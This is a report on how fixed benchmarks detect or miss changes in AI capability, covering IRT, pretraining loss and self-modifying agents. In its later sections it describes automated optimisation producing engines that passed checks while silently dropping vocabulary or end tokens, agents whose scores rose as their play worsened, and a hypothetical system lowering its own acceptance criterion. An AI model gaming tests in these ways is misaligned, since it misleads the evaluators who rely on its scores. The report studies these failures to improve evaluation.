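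By 2026 it was largely settled that some jumps in performance come from the scoring rule and others don't. Predicting new abilities remains the harder problem. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarizes the abilities Pachocki matched to it. GPT-3.5, at a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and below 0.8 OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says it was not obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. Drawing a smooth curve after the abilities have appeared doesn't help an evaluator decide what to test for next.

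### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019, is probably the clearest case of a fixed suite detecting a large change. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5 percent in 2024. In December of that year the ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, reported that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7 percent on 100 puzzles that were not public.

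Noise can't explain a difference of 70 points. Easier puzzles can't explain it either, because the suite was frozen, and ruling out that explanation is the great advantage of freezing one. However, the strict scoring may have made the improvement look more sudden than it was, and o3's predecessor, o1, had scored roughly 30 percent at its best settings.

The result didn't show what had caused the gain, because several things had changed at once. OpenAI had trained o3 with much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for reaching correct answers. The system also wrote far more reasoning for each puzzle and drew several samples. The 75.7 percent score came from six samples per puzzle, and using 1,024 raised it to 87.5 percent. OpenAI had also trained this version on three quarters of the public training puzzles, which are separate from the test but similar in form. Chollet suggested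 that o3 was searching through possible chains of reasoning, but he made clear that this was a guess, and the grids o3 produced could not confirm it.

Later results show that the score depended heavily on the model version and the test suite. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version, and at its medium setting it scored 53 percent, and about 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor. An observer who treats "abstract reasoning" as a single ability would see the December result as a very large change in that ability. Deciding whether to add a new variable, such as the ability to use long written reasoning, required evidence from outside the puzzles.

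Scores on the successor suites have since jumped too. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 17.6 percent with GPT-5.1 Thinking to 52.9 percent with GPT-5.2 Thinking, released four weeks later. In 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive environments instead of static puzzles. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize called it a step change and said Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels.

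The comparison with earlier systems is harder to interpret. According to the software company MindStudio, Astra was tested with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between steps, while the older systems on OpenAI's chart were tested under less favourable conditions. Testing Astra this way is reasonable if its users get the same feature, but the adapter may account for part of the gap. Measuring how much would require rerunning the older systems with it.

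### Two systems with the same total

Item results can show that two systems with the same score solve very different items. A suite might have 100 items in four groups of 25, with difficulties of −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a discrimination of 1 for every item. If System A solves the 50 easiest items and System B solves the 25 easiest and the 25 hardest, both score 50. Because all the items discriminate equally, the item response formula gives both systems an ability of θ = 0.

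| Items | Expected passes at θ = 0 | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 easiest (b = −3) | 23.8 | 25 | 25 |
| Next 25 (b = −1) | 18.3 | 25 | 0 |
| Next 25 (b = 1) | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 hardest (b = 3) | 1.2 | 0 | 25 |

System B's results match the expected column very poorly. If θ = 0 described the system well, its chance of passing all 25 of the hardest items would be below 1 in 10³³.

Psychometricians measure such mismatches with fit statistics. One of these, called outfit, averages the following quantity over all the items, where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail and P is the predicted chance of passing:

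(x − P)² / (P(1 − P))

The average, called outfit, should be near 1 if the formula describes the system well. Unlikely results raise it most: each pass on one of the hardest items adds about 20 to the sum, while each pass on one of the easiest adds only 0.05. System B has an outfit of 5.8. System A's is 0.21, which is unusually low because its results follow item difficulty more closely than chance should allow, but a single ability still summarizes the system reasonably well.

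In *Applying IRT to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses to Multiple-Choice Assessments* (2025), Strugatski and Alexandron used this kind of statistic to try to detect students who let a chatbot answer their exams. The answers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini deviated from the patterns expected of human test-takers, and the chatbots also differed from one another. A difficulty scale fitted to people can therefore be a poor guide to which questions are hard for an AI system.

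A test item shows differential item functioning if people of equal ability have different chances of passing it depending on their group. Test publishers check for this to find questions that are unfair to, say, non-native speakers. An evaluator could use the same check to compare AI systems from before and after a change in training methods. Suppose an item with discrimination a = 1 has a difficulty of 1 for the older systems and −1 for the newer ones. At the same general ability, θ = 0, an older system passes it 27 percent of the time and a newer one 73 percent, so the newer systems have gained something that the general score doesn't measure.

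The method needs many systems in each group. A hundred runs of one system can't replace them, because every run shares that system's peculiarities. The method also depends on most items staying as difficult as they were before the update, since the evaluator uses those items to match the groups. If an update made every item easier by the same amount, the results would show a rise in ability and no unusual items.

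With results from many systems, an evaluator can also use factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that systems tend to pass or fail together and attributes each group to one underlying ability. A new skill that several systems have acquired to different degrees will usually show up as an extra factor. If only one system has the skill, fit statistics for that system are more useful, because a single system barely affects the correlations between items.

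### What else can cause misfit

System B may have learned a new way of solving problems that works on the hardest items but interferes with easier ones. If so, the observer needs to add a second ability to the formula, and that second ability is an innovation. But the same pattern would appear if the answers to the 25 hardest items were in System B's training data (contamination), if wrong answers to those items were marked correct, or if a broken test environment made the middle 50 impossible to pass.

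In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used misfit to find bad questions. They reasoned that if an average score is a fair summary of a system, each item's statistics should fall within certain ranges. They flagged items outside those ranges in nine benchmarks and asked experts to review them. In the best case, 84 percent of the flagged questions had real problems. An evaluator who read every anomaly on such a benchmark as a sign of a new ability would usually be wrong.

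If one item gives unexpected results for nearly every system, the item is probably faulty. If many items give unexpected results for only one system, the cause is more likely the system, which may have gained a new skill or seen leaked answers. New items of the same kind can show which, since only a skill should carry over to them. The tests for the Pylint item in SWE-bench Verified require a function name that the task never mentions, so a system that passes it but fails easier repairs has probably seen the published fix.

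Searching for patterns also produces false alarms. An evaluator who divides a suite into 20 categories and tests each for a change at the usual 5 percent level has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one apparent change when nothing has changed. An apparent change in one category is a reason to write more items of that type before announcing a new skill.

### Epoch AI's index and its real-work test

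The Epoch Capabilities Index applies a one-ability formula to whole benchmarks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes it as 37 benchmarks combined into a single number. Its formula has the same shape as the one for items:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply benchmark scores rise with capability. The index estimates D for each benchmark, so it can compare systems tested on different benchmarks and keep rising after older ones saturate. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

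The uncertainty in scores is large compared with the change most updates produce. Epoch AI's index puts GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.1, with an interval from 153.0 to 157.2, and GPT-5.3 Codex, released two months later, at 156.2, with an interval from 153.7 to 159.7. These intervals overlap, and the index doesn't establish that the newer system is better. The rise from o3, at 147.1, to GPT-5.2 Pro is much too large for this uncertainty to explain.

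Two systems with the same C should get the same expected score on every benchmark, so the index cannot represent a system that is better at one kind of work and worse at another. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found such differences in a table of benchmark results. The strongest pattern in the table was general capability. The next strongest separated out systems that did well on agentic tasks, in which they take many actions with tools, but relatively badly on mathematics and images. Anthropic's Claude systems were at one end of this pattern, hence the name "Claudiness".

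Trends in the index also average over different kinds of tasks. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures, including the index, around the time that systems that reason at length arrived. The fourth measure, built from a programming benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed steady progress. That benchmark allows five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training may not have focused on such restricted settings. Training and computing changed in several ways within the same few months, so the timing alone doesn't show which changes contributed to the speedup.

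nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments begun in 2024, breaks the index down by developer. OpenAI's systems began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The line for the best system in the world followed OpenAI in the earlier period and Anthropic later, which made two separate changes look like one continuing trend. He suspects that both developers sped up for the same reason, large-scale reinforcement learning, which would make the later change old news arriving at a second company. The data for Anthropic are sparse, as he says, but anyone who explains a bend in the combined line should check whose systems were on it.

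A single number can hide differences between AI systems. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six recent systems on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the index. But on these tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of the standard Epoch AI expects from employees, 17 points below Fable 5.2. No system fully met the standard on any task.

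This is hard to explain with a single ability, but it doesn't prove that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, and had more than twice Fable's pass rate on a set of legal assignments. OpenAI chose which results to publish, and Epoch AI's tasks come from one small research organisation. The simplest explanation is that each system is better at some kinds of work. The pattern in Epoch AI's 2025 analysis may explain part of the gap, since Epoch AI's work involves a lot of research with tools, but nobody has shown that it does.

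Epoch AI also read the work and found weaknesses that no score showed. On research tasks, the systems reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying important findings. They preferred their own output to better work by people. Automatic scoring can miss such weaknesses even in ordinary programming. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, a list of short studies by a group that evaluates AI systems, reports that maintainers would have rejected about half of the SWE-bench Verified solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. If an update made a system's code much easier to maintain, maintainers would notice, but the pass rate might not change.

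### Faster progress without a named ability

Pretraining loss avoids the problems of all-or-nothing scoring because it has no pass mark, so even a tiny improvement changes it. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a network learns to predict the next token in a text. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A network that always gave the right token a probability of 40 percent would have a loss of 0.92, and one that gave it 47 percent would have a loss of 0.76.

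Pachocki's record covers 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each model's loss on the same passages from its own code, which it had kept out of training. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.90 to 0.75 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate, but takes about one at the new rate.

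The factor of seven depends on the fit. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* also mentions a concern about the early part of the curve, that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a network has a total loss of 250 on a passage. If the passage contains 250 tokens, the average loss per token is 1.0, but if longer tokens reduce the count to 200, the average rises to 1.25 even though the predictions are no worse. An uncorrected change would have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the later acceleration look larger than it was. thezvi doubts that the shape of the curve is an artifact, although OpenAI concedes that it used few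 test passages.

The curve doesn't show what caused the acceleration, if it is real. OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to AI systems automating the work. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests, more specifically, that OpenAI struggled with pretraining for two years and then applied two years' worth of ordinary research at once. If so, the fast decline is temporary catch-up and should slow down again. The data so far fit both this explanation and a lasting change of pace.

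The loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which systems learn to solve scientific problems and write code. He compared the losses of OpenAI's networks with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists the figures.

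| AI system | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Results on ARC-AGI-1 improved greatly from GPT-4o to o3, but the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four systems, yet its index score is lower than that of o1 or o3.

The reverse happened in 2026, when the loss began to fall much faster but, according to Techkoll, neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index showed a break in its trend. In a note of 5 December, METR researchers hypothesized that systems also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which can raise benchmark scores with little change in the loss. If they are right, the two frozen measures respond to different parts of the same systems, and a developer who tracked only one would have missed a major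 change in either 2024 or 2026.

The loss curve also doesn't show what a system has learned. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's systems began producing groundbreaking mathematics after an upgrade to a network with a loss of about 0.76. OpenAI noticed because it had been giving its systems open mathematical problems for more than a year. But thezvi cautions that the lower loss may not have caused the improvement, since many other things were getting better at the same time. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

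## AI systems that change their own structure

People made the updates described so far, but some AI systems also change themselves by saving notes, building tools or rewriting the code around the network. Their designers often use the same fixed suite to decide which changes to keep and to show that the system has improved.

### Levels of self-modification

*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) distinguishes between rules, mechanisms and criteria. Rules govern what a system does, mechanisms change the rules, and criteria determine which changes count as good. In ordinary training, the weights are the rules, the optimizer is the mechanism and the loss function is the criterion. A modification is deeper if it changes a control rule or a mechanism, and deepest if it changes a criterion.

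The table applies this scheme to an AI agent, with invented examples.

| What the agent changes | Example | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | It saves a note about how to run a project's tests | Local rule, if the note affects later actions |
| Tools and prompts | It writes itself a search tool | Local rule |
| Surrounding code | It starts to plan before editing files | Local or control rule |
| Weights | It trains its network on its own solutions | Local rule |
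| Procedure for making changes | It studies ten failures before each change instead of one | Mechanism |
| Criterion for accepting changes | It stops requiring that new versions be as fast as old ones | Criterion |

A deeper change doesn't necessarily have a larger effect. New weights can transform what a system does, while a new acceptance criterion, which is a deeper change, may make no difference for weeks. A system can also make deep changes to its own mechanisms without representing those mechanisms.

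Whether a change counts as self-modification depends on what the observer includes in the system. When a developer's software trains a network, the network doesn't modify itself, but a system that includes both the network and the software does.

Koch argues that any definite evaluation needs a criterion that stays stable throughout. The system may revise that criterion later, but judging the revision requires something else to stay stable. Any guarantee that a change is an improvement is therefore relative to the criterion held fixed while judging it.

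Suppose a system must pass 90 of 100 tests but passes only 80. If it lowers its own requirement to 75, it succeeds by its own standard, but its test score is still 80. This is a good reason to keep a frozen suite where the system cannot edit it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with test results. Their system began as one simple coding agent, which had a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet network, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeated this loop 80 times:

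1. **Choose a parent.** The program picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. Every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. **Propose a change.** A language model reads the logs of the parent's tests, usually for one failed task, and suggests a new feature.
3. **Edit the code.** The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. **Test the child.** The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it does well enough it goes on to a set of 60, and the strongest agents attempt 200.
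5. **Keep or discard it.** The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Keeping weaker agents allows a feature that doesn't help at first to become useful several generations later. The best score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and in a separate experiment from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. The new features included better editing tools and ways of handling long inputs, but no changes to the network's weights.

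The parent's code does the editing, so editing that code can also affect how the system makes later edits. But the rules for choosing parents, the archive, the procedure for requesting proposals and the benchmark stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that scored higher on the benchmark would also be better at modifying itself, because the benchmark and self-modification both involve coding.

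### How the score rose

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tested this account using the system's public logs. When a task prompted a change, the program had picked that task at random from those the parent failed. If the task's logs guided the change, the child should pass that task more often than the other tasks its parent failed.

Across 145 changes in six runs, including comparison runs, 12 children repaired the task that had prompted the change, while about 16 would have done so by chance. This doesn't show that the feedback was useless, because a change that removes a cause shared by every failure would repair them all equally. The prompt also asked for general improvements rather than a fix for that task.

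A typical change on SWE-bench repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. A simulation of the loop used changes that were neutral on average but varied in quality as much as the real ones. The best simulated agent had a median score of 51 percent, almost the same as the real score of 50 percent. The simulation's settings came from the same runs, so the result shows only that selection among undirected changes is enough to explain the rise.

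Such a rise can still be genuine, since natural selection also works on undirected variation, but it is weak evidence that the system learned to improve itself. He found no sign that higher-scoring agents made better changes, which counts against the assumption behind the design.

In a separate experiment, He had a small language model revise its own instructions after seeing one failed question and the correct answer. The feedback did guide these revisions, which fixed 52 percent of the questions shown and 27 percent of the other failures. But overall accuracy fell by 19 points on average, partly because many revisions rewrote a line that controlled the length and format of answers. An evaluator who retested only the question shown would have recorded a success in about half of the cases.

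### When a change is safe to accept

A system that learns from its failures needs a rule that weighs repairs against new errors. Cai and colleagues derive one for agents that change their surrounding code and keep the network fixed. Let J be the agent's average reward over users' tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let Z be its failure rate. L is the gain on tasks the agent now fails, multiplied by Z. D is the average size of the change, up or down, on tasks it now handles. (A task that it solves half the time counts half in each group.) Then

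J(new) − J(old) ≥ L − (1 − Z)D.

Suppose an agent fails 40 percent of the time and a change raises its reward on failed tasks by 0.2 on average. Then L is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. If D is 0.05, the overall gain is at least 0.08 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.05. If D is 0.15, the bound is −0.01, so the change may lower the average reward overall.

An evaluator has to estimate these quantities from a sample of tasks. Cai and colleagues therefore subtract error margins and accept a change only if the resulting lower bound is positive. They prove that this rule limits the probability of accepting a change that doesn't help. The guaranteed gains also add up over successive changes. If each of 20 decisions has at most a 0.25 percent chance of error, all 20 guarantees hold with a probability of at least 95 percent.

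The proofs assume that the reward stays fixed and that users bring the same mix of tasks whichever version of the agent they have. The test tasks must represent that mix and be separate from the failures that prompted the change. A frozen suite keeps the reward fixed, but it satisfies the other conditions only if its designers sampled users' tasks and the system hasn't used those tasks to write its change. Even then, the theorem covers only one decision, because the sample can't be reused after the change is adopted.

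The rule can also be too cautious. Cai and colleagues generated 288 changes to an agent that solves data-science problems. On separate tasks, about a third appeared to meet their target for improvement, but the rule accepted only two. One rejected change had an estimated gain on failed tasks of 14.6 points, but its lower bound was 3.8, below the target of 5. Further runs on 56 tasks supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points, but that figure applies only to those tasks and is weak evidence of how much users would gain.

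The rule counts the whole allowed change on tasks the agent now handles as a possible loss, which creates a ceiling. If an agent succeeds on 96 percent of tasks and the allowed change is 0.05, the ceiling is 1 − 0.96 × 0.05, or 95.2 percent, before accounting for measurement error. That is below the agent's current success rate, so the rule can't accept any further improvement, though the agent may still be able to improve. Cai and colleagues show that a rule that measures each candidate's actual losses can exceed this ceiling.

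### Reusing a suite to accept many changes

Cai and colleagues require new test data after every accepted change because the old labels describe the previous agent's failures and the old data helped to choose the new agent. When an agent is selected for doing well on certain tasks, its scores on those tasks tend to overstate its ability.

Part of this error comes from chance variation between runs. Suppose 80 versions of an agent each have a 50 percent chance of solving each of 100 tasks. The versions are equally good, but the highest score will average about 62 percent. Running the top-scoring version again would reveal the mistake, because its score would probably fall back towards 50 percent.

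Rerunning the suite doesn't help if the change suits these particular tasks. Suppose a change permanently alters the results on 13 of 58 tasks, as a typical change did in He's analysis, and each result is equally likely to have improved or worsened. The net effect has a standard deviation of √13, or about 3.6 tasks. The best of ten such changes will gain nearly 10 percentage points on average. That gain will appear on every rerun, but the expected gain on new tasks is zero.

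The Darwin Gödel Machine used the same benchmark to suggest changes, select agents and report progress. According to He, the model that proposed changes also read the results of the hidden tests. This makes overfitting a serious possibility. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the new features also helped with other networks and benchmarks, so the features were not suited only to the original tasks.

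A separate set of tasks protects against this problem only if it plays no part in selection. Cai and colleagues describe a system called Self-Harness that accepts a change if the score rises on either a development set or a held-out set and falls on neither. This filter is sensible, but it uses the held-out set to help choose the agent, so an unbiased final score requires a third set.

### Fast engines with missing parts

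Repeated selection can also damage abilities that a suite doesn't test. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEIS*, had coding agents speed up an inference engine, the software that runs a trained network to produce text. The agents themselves stayed fixed, so this was not strictly self-modification, but the process of making, testing and keeping changes was similar.

Xu and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 24 chains of 20 sessions, each lasting up to two hours. A new engine had to give nearly the same output as the original, which included choosing the same most likely next token at least 90 percent of the time. Any engine that passed could become the starting point for the next session, even if it was slower.

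The best engine produced 1,942 tokens per second, up from 594. It scored 58.5 percent on the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 57.4 for the original, and was about as good as the original at finding information in long texts. Code inspection found no missing parts. This is good evidence of a real gain in speed when handling one request at a time, which was the only kind of work tested.

Other engines passed the checks then in use and still had serious faults. Xu and colleagues describe four cases:

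- An early check used multiple-choice questions and read the answers from a single pass over the prompt. One engine matched the original on every question but did worse when it had to write answers, because the check never ran the altered code that generates text token by token.
- The speed test used outputs of a fixed length. One engine removed the token that ends a response, passed the test, and then kept writing until it reached the length limit.
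- An engine that reused stored information worked on a repeated prompt but could hang when the requests varied.
- One engine left out about 39 percent of the vocabulary. Its GSM8K score fell by only 1.4 points, because those problems are in English and have numerical answers. Xu and colleagues found the omission by reading the code.

A search for speed favours computing only part of the vocabulary, because this saves time, unless a test requires the missing words. Ordinary programming mistakes are not selected in this way to fall into gaps in the suite. A suite that is adequate for checking occasional human edits may therefore be inadequate for thousands of automated ones.

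Better tests helped, but people wrote them after discovering the faults by other means. Xu and colleagues added tests for normal endings, which rejected 14 sessions. A test with varied requests let an agent find and repair the hanging fault by itself.

Some of the final engines also did much worse outside the development tests than on them. One was 2.39 times as fast as the original on the development tests but only 0.77 times as fast on held-out ones. Two others passed every development check but lost nearly 30 points on the long-text task.

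### Higher scores and lost games in Gomoku

*Artifact-to-Capability* (Ban, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same kind of gap in agents that learn from experience. It used Gomoku, a board game in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins. Rules can determine which moves are good in many positions, and researchers can replay any position exactly.

Three methods started from the same language model. Reflexion writes itself reminders, Voyager builds a library of small programs, and a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its strategy code. All three accumulated material, changed their moves and improved on some measure of performance. Ban and colleagues then tested them on 1,876 fixed positions and in complete games.

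Reflexion's pass rate on 1,756 positions from real games rose from 8.0 percent to between 9.2 and 10.3 percent. A move passes if it is legal and also does what the position requires, so the rate is a product:

P(pass) = P(legal) × P(pass, given legal).

Without reminders, 49.8 percent of the agent's moves were legal and 16.0 percent of those were good, for a pass rate of 8.0 percent. With one set of reminders, 83.5 percent were legal and 12.3 percent of those were good, for a pass rate of 10.3 percent. The pass rate rose because the agent made far fewer illegal moves, even though its legal moves were good less often. Ban and colleagues don't count this as a gain in capability. That is too strict, since following the rules is a useful ability, but they are right that the pass rate is misleading as a measure of tactical skill.

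Voyager learned to create an open four, a row of four stones with both ends free. It went from creating one in none of 20 games to creating one in all of them, but it still lost every game. An open four lets a player win on the next move, but Voyager's main program first checked whether the opponent was threatening to win, so it blocked the threat and never reached its instruction to take the win. Each part worked alone, so separate tests of the parts would not have found the fault. The 20 games followed only four different sequences of moves, so they are weaker evidence than 20 different games would be.

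The measures conflicted most for the third method. Every game in this table was against the same program, which looks two moves ahead.

| Version | Positions passed | Games won out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial strategy | 48.7% | 20 |
| OB-3 | 70.5% | 19 |
| OB-5 | 64.6% | 9 |
| OB-6 | 63.0% | 0 |
| OB-7 (final) | 63.0% | 0 |

Comparing only the first and last versions would show a gain of more than 14 points on the positions and a collapse in the games. The score that guided the changes more than doubled between the first accepted version and the last. The study shows that an agent can get worse at winning while its score rises, its behaviour changes and its store of learned material grows. Each method evolved in only one small setting, so the results don't show how common these failures are.

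### Switching the learned material off

Comparing scores before and after learning also leaves the cause of a gain uncertain. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with EvoPathBench, a simulated trading benchmark. The network and tools stay fixed, and the agent can change only its saved memories, skills or workflows. The agent completes five learning episodes in a set order. The researchers freeze a copy of it before the first episode and after each one, then test every copy on episodes that the agent can't learn from.

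They compare each copy with an agent that never updates its saved material, and with the same copy when it can't access that material. Suppose an agent's score rises from 40 to 55. If the score falls to 41 with the saved skills switched off, the skills probably produced the gain. If it stays at 54, something else did. The results are easiest to interpret when the agent's other parts are fixed, as they are here, because an agent that had rewritten its code around a memory file might fail without the file for reasons unrelated to its contents.

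The benchmark has 1,800 sequences of episodes, and Lin and colleagues tested ten configurations. SkillBoost, a method that revises written skills, beat the agent without updates by 1.60 points on familiar kinds of episodes and 0.54 on altered ones. Switching its skills off lowered its score on held-out episodes by 1.24 points, which is good evidence that the skills mattered. SkillOpt gained 0.76 points on familiar episodes but lost 0.27 on altered ones, and switching its skills off made almost no difference overall.

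In other sequences, Lin and colleagues changed the relation the agent had been learning after three episodes, then ran two more under the new relation. For instance, an agent might learn to buy after prices fall because they usually rebound, and then enter a market where falling prices keep falling. An agent that has stored only "buy after a fall" should do badly there, while one that can revise its rules should recover. After correction for multiple comparisons, no method showed a statistically reliable ability to revise its rules.

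Testing after every update also revealed losses that did not show up in the averages. When the agents went on to learn unrelated tasks, SkillOpt's score on the original task fell slightly less often than that of the agent without updates. But in the worst tenth of its results, SkillOpt lost an average of 12.7 points, compared with 7.5 for the other agent.

Lin and colleagues then examined how a system chooses among possible updates and found that repeated selection led to overfitting, as expected. Increasing the number of candidates from one to four raised the gain on familiar episodes by 0.19 points but lowered it on altered ones by 1.46. Stricter acceptance rules halved the rate of harmful updates, from 12.4 to 6.2 percent, but also rejected improvements in 16.5 percent of cases. These rules helped mainly by accepting fewer updates, since the internal tests agreed with the held-out results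 about as often without them (57 percent) as with them (56 percent).

### Better procedures behind an unchanged score

Comparing scores from before and after a self-modification can reveal the change only if it has affected the system's results on the suite's items by the second test. New tools, prompts, code and weights can affect those results immediately. New memories can do so only if the system can load them during the test, so a suite that clears the memory before each item will miss them. A new procedure for making changes, or a new criterion for accepting them, usually affects the score only through later changes.

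Suppose two agents pass the same 50 of 100 items today, but one gains 1 point in each round of self-modification and the other gains 3. After ten rounds, they score 60 and 80. If the second agent acquired its better procedure for modifying itself yesterday, comparing its scores from just before and just after would show no change.

An agent's score can rise even as it loses the ability to improve further. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which an accepted change improves the agent but leaves it with no chance of generating another acceptable change.

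Getting better at a task is less likely to make a system better at modifying itself when the task isn't coding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that a system that gets better at writing poetry does not necessarily get better at editing its own code. They extended the Darwin Gödel Machine so that it could also rewrite the part of itself that proposes and makes changes. Among other things, the extended system gave itself a lasting memory and a way to track its performance.

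To test whether such improvements were general, Zhang and colleagues developed agents on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then had them produce new agents for grading Olympiad-level mathematics solutions. The transferred agents were still effective at this. Nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes changes rather than the part that performs tasks. This is direct evidence that a procedure for improvement can itself improve in ways that carry over to new work. However, the networks and task sets were fixed, and they don't claim that the improvement would continue without limit or accelerate.

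Another approach is to judge an agent by its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a 2025 successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, combines the scores of all of an agent's descendants. An agent with an ordinary score can rank highly if its descendants do well.

The analysis by He includes a simpler measure of the same kind, the share of attempted changes that produce a working agent. When agents edited themselves on SWE-bench, this share rose from 43 percent in the first half of the run to 55 percent in the second. When the original agent did all the editing, it fell from 42 to 23 percent. An agent's own benchmark score doesn't measure this difference.

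A fixed suite could directly test the ability to improve agents by including improvement as a task. Each procedure would get the same starting agent and budget, and evaluators would score the agents it produced on tasks not used in the process. Such a test needs many runs, because luck has a large effect on each one. In He's simulations of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the middle 90 percent of runs reached best scores between 37 and 65 percent, although every run used the same settings. The real system reached 50 percent, and the version in which the original agent did all the editing reached 39 percent. Both scores are within that range, so one run of each can't establish that self-editing was the better procedure.

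## When scores stop being informative

A suite that distinguishes AI systems well when it comes out may distinguish them poorly two years later, even if its items and scoring stay the same. Its scores can become less informative in four ways, each with its own observable sign.

| Cause | What has happened | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Nearly all the items have become easy | The best systems score near the top, and the gaps between them are within the noise |
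| Contamination | Test material was in the training data | The system can recite tasks or answers, and does worse on new items of the same kind |
| Optimisation for the suite | Developers have trained or tuned the system on similar tasks | Scores rise faster than results on other tests of the same ability |
| Expiry | The system has changed since the test | The score shows nothing, but version records or a rerun may |

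One suite can suffer from several of these at once, as SWE-bench Verified did.

### How much one item reveals

Psychometricians measure saturation with item information, which describes how precisely an item's result can locate a test-taker's ability. It follows from the item response formula. If ability θ rises by a small amount δ, the chance of passing, P, rises by aP(1 − P)δ, where a is the item's discrimination. A single result also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(P(1 − P)). Dividing the rise by this noise gives a√(P(1 − P))δ, and squaring that for δ = 1 gives the item's information:

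I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

The information from independent items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the total. For 100 items with a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 0, the results are:

| Ability θ | Chance of passing an item | Information per item | Standard error from 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5625 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.336 | 0.17 |
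| 2 | 95% | 0.102 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 98.9% | 0.024 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 99.75% | 0.0055 | 1.34 |

At θ = 4 the error is ten times as large as at θ = 0, though that figure is only approximate. A system with θ = 4 gets a perfect score about 78 percent of the time, and one with θ = 5 about 95 percent of the time. After a perfect score, the formula gives no finite best estimate of ability, because a higher θ always fits the result slightly better.

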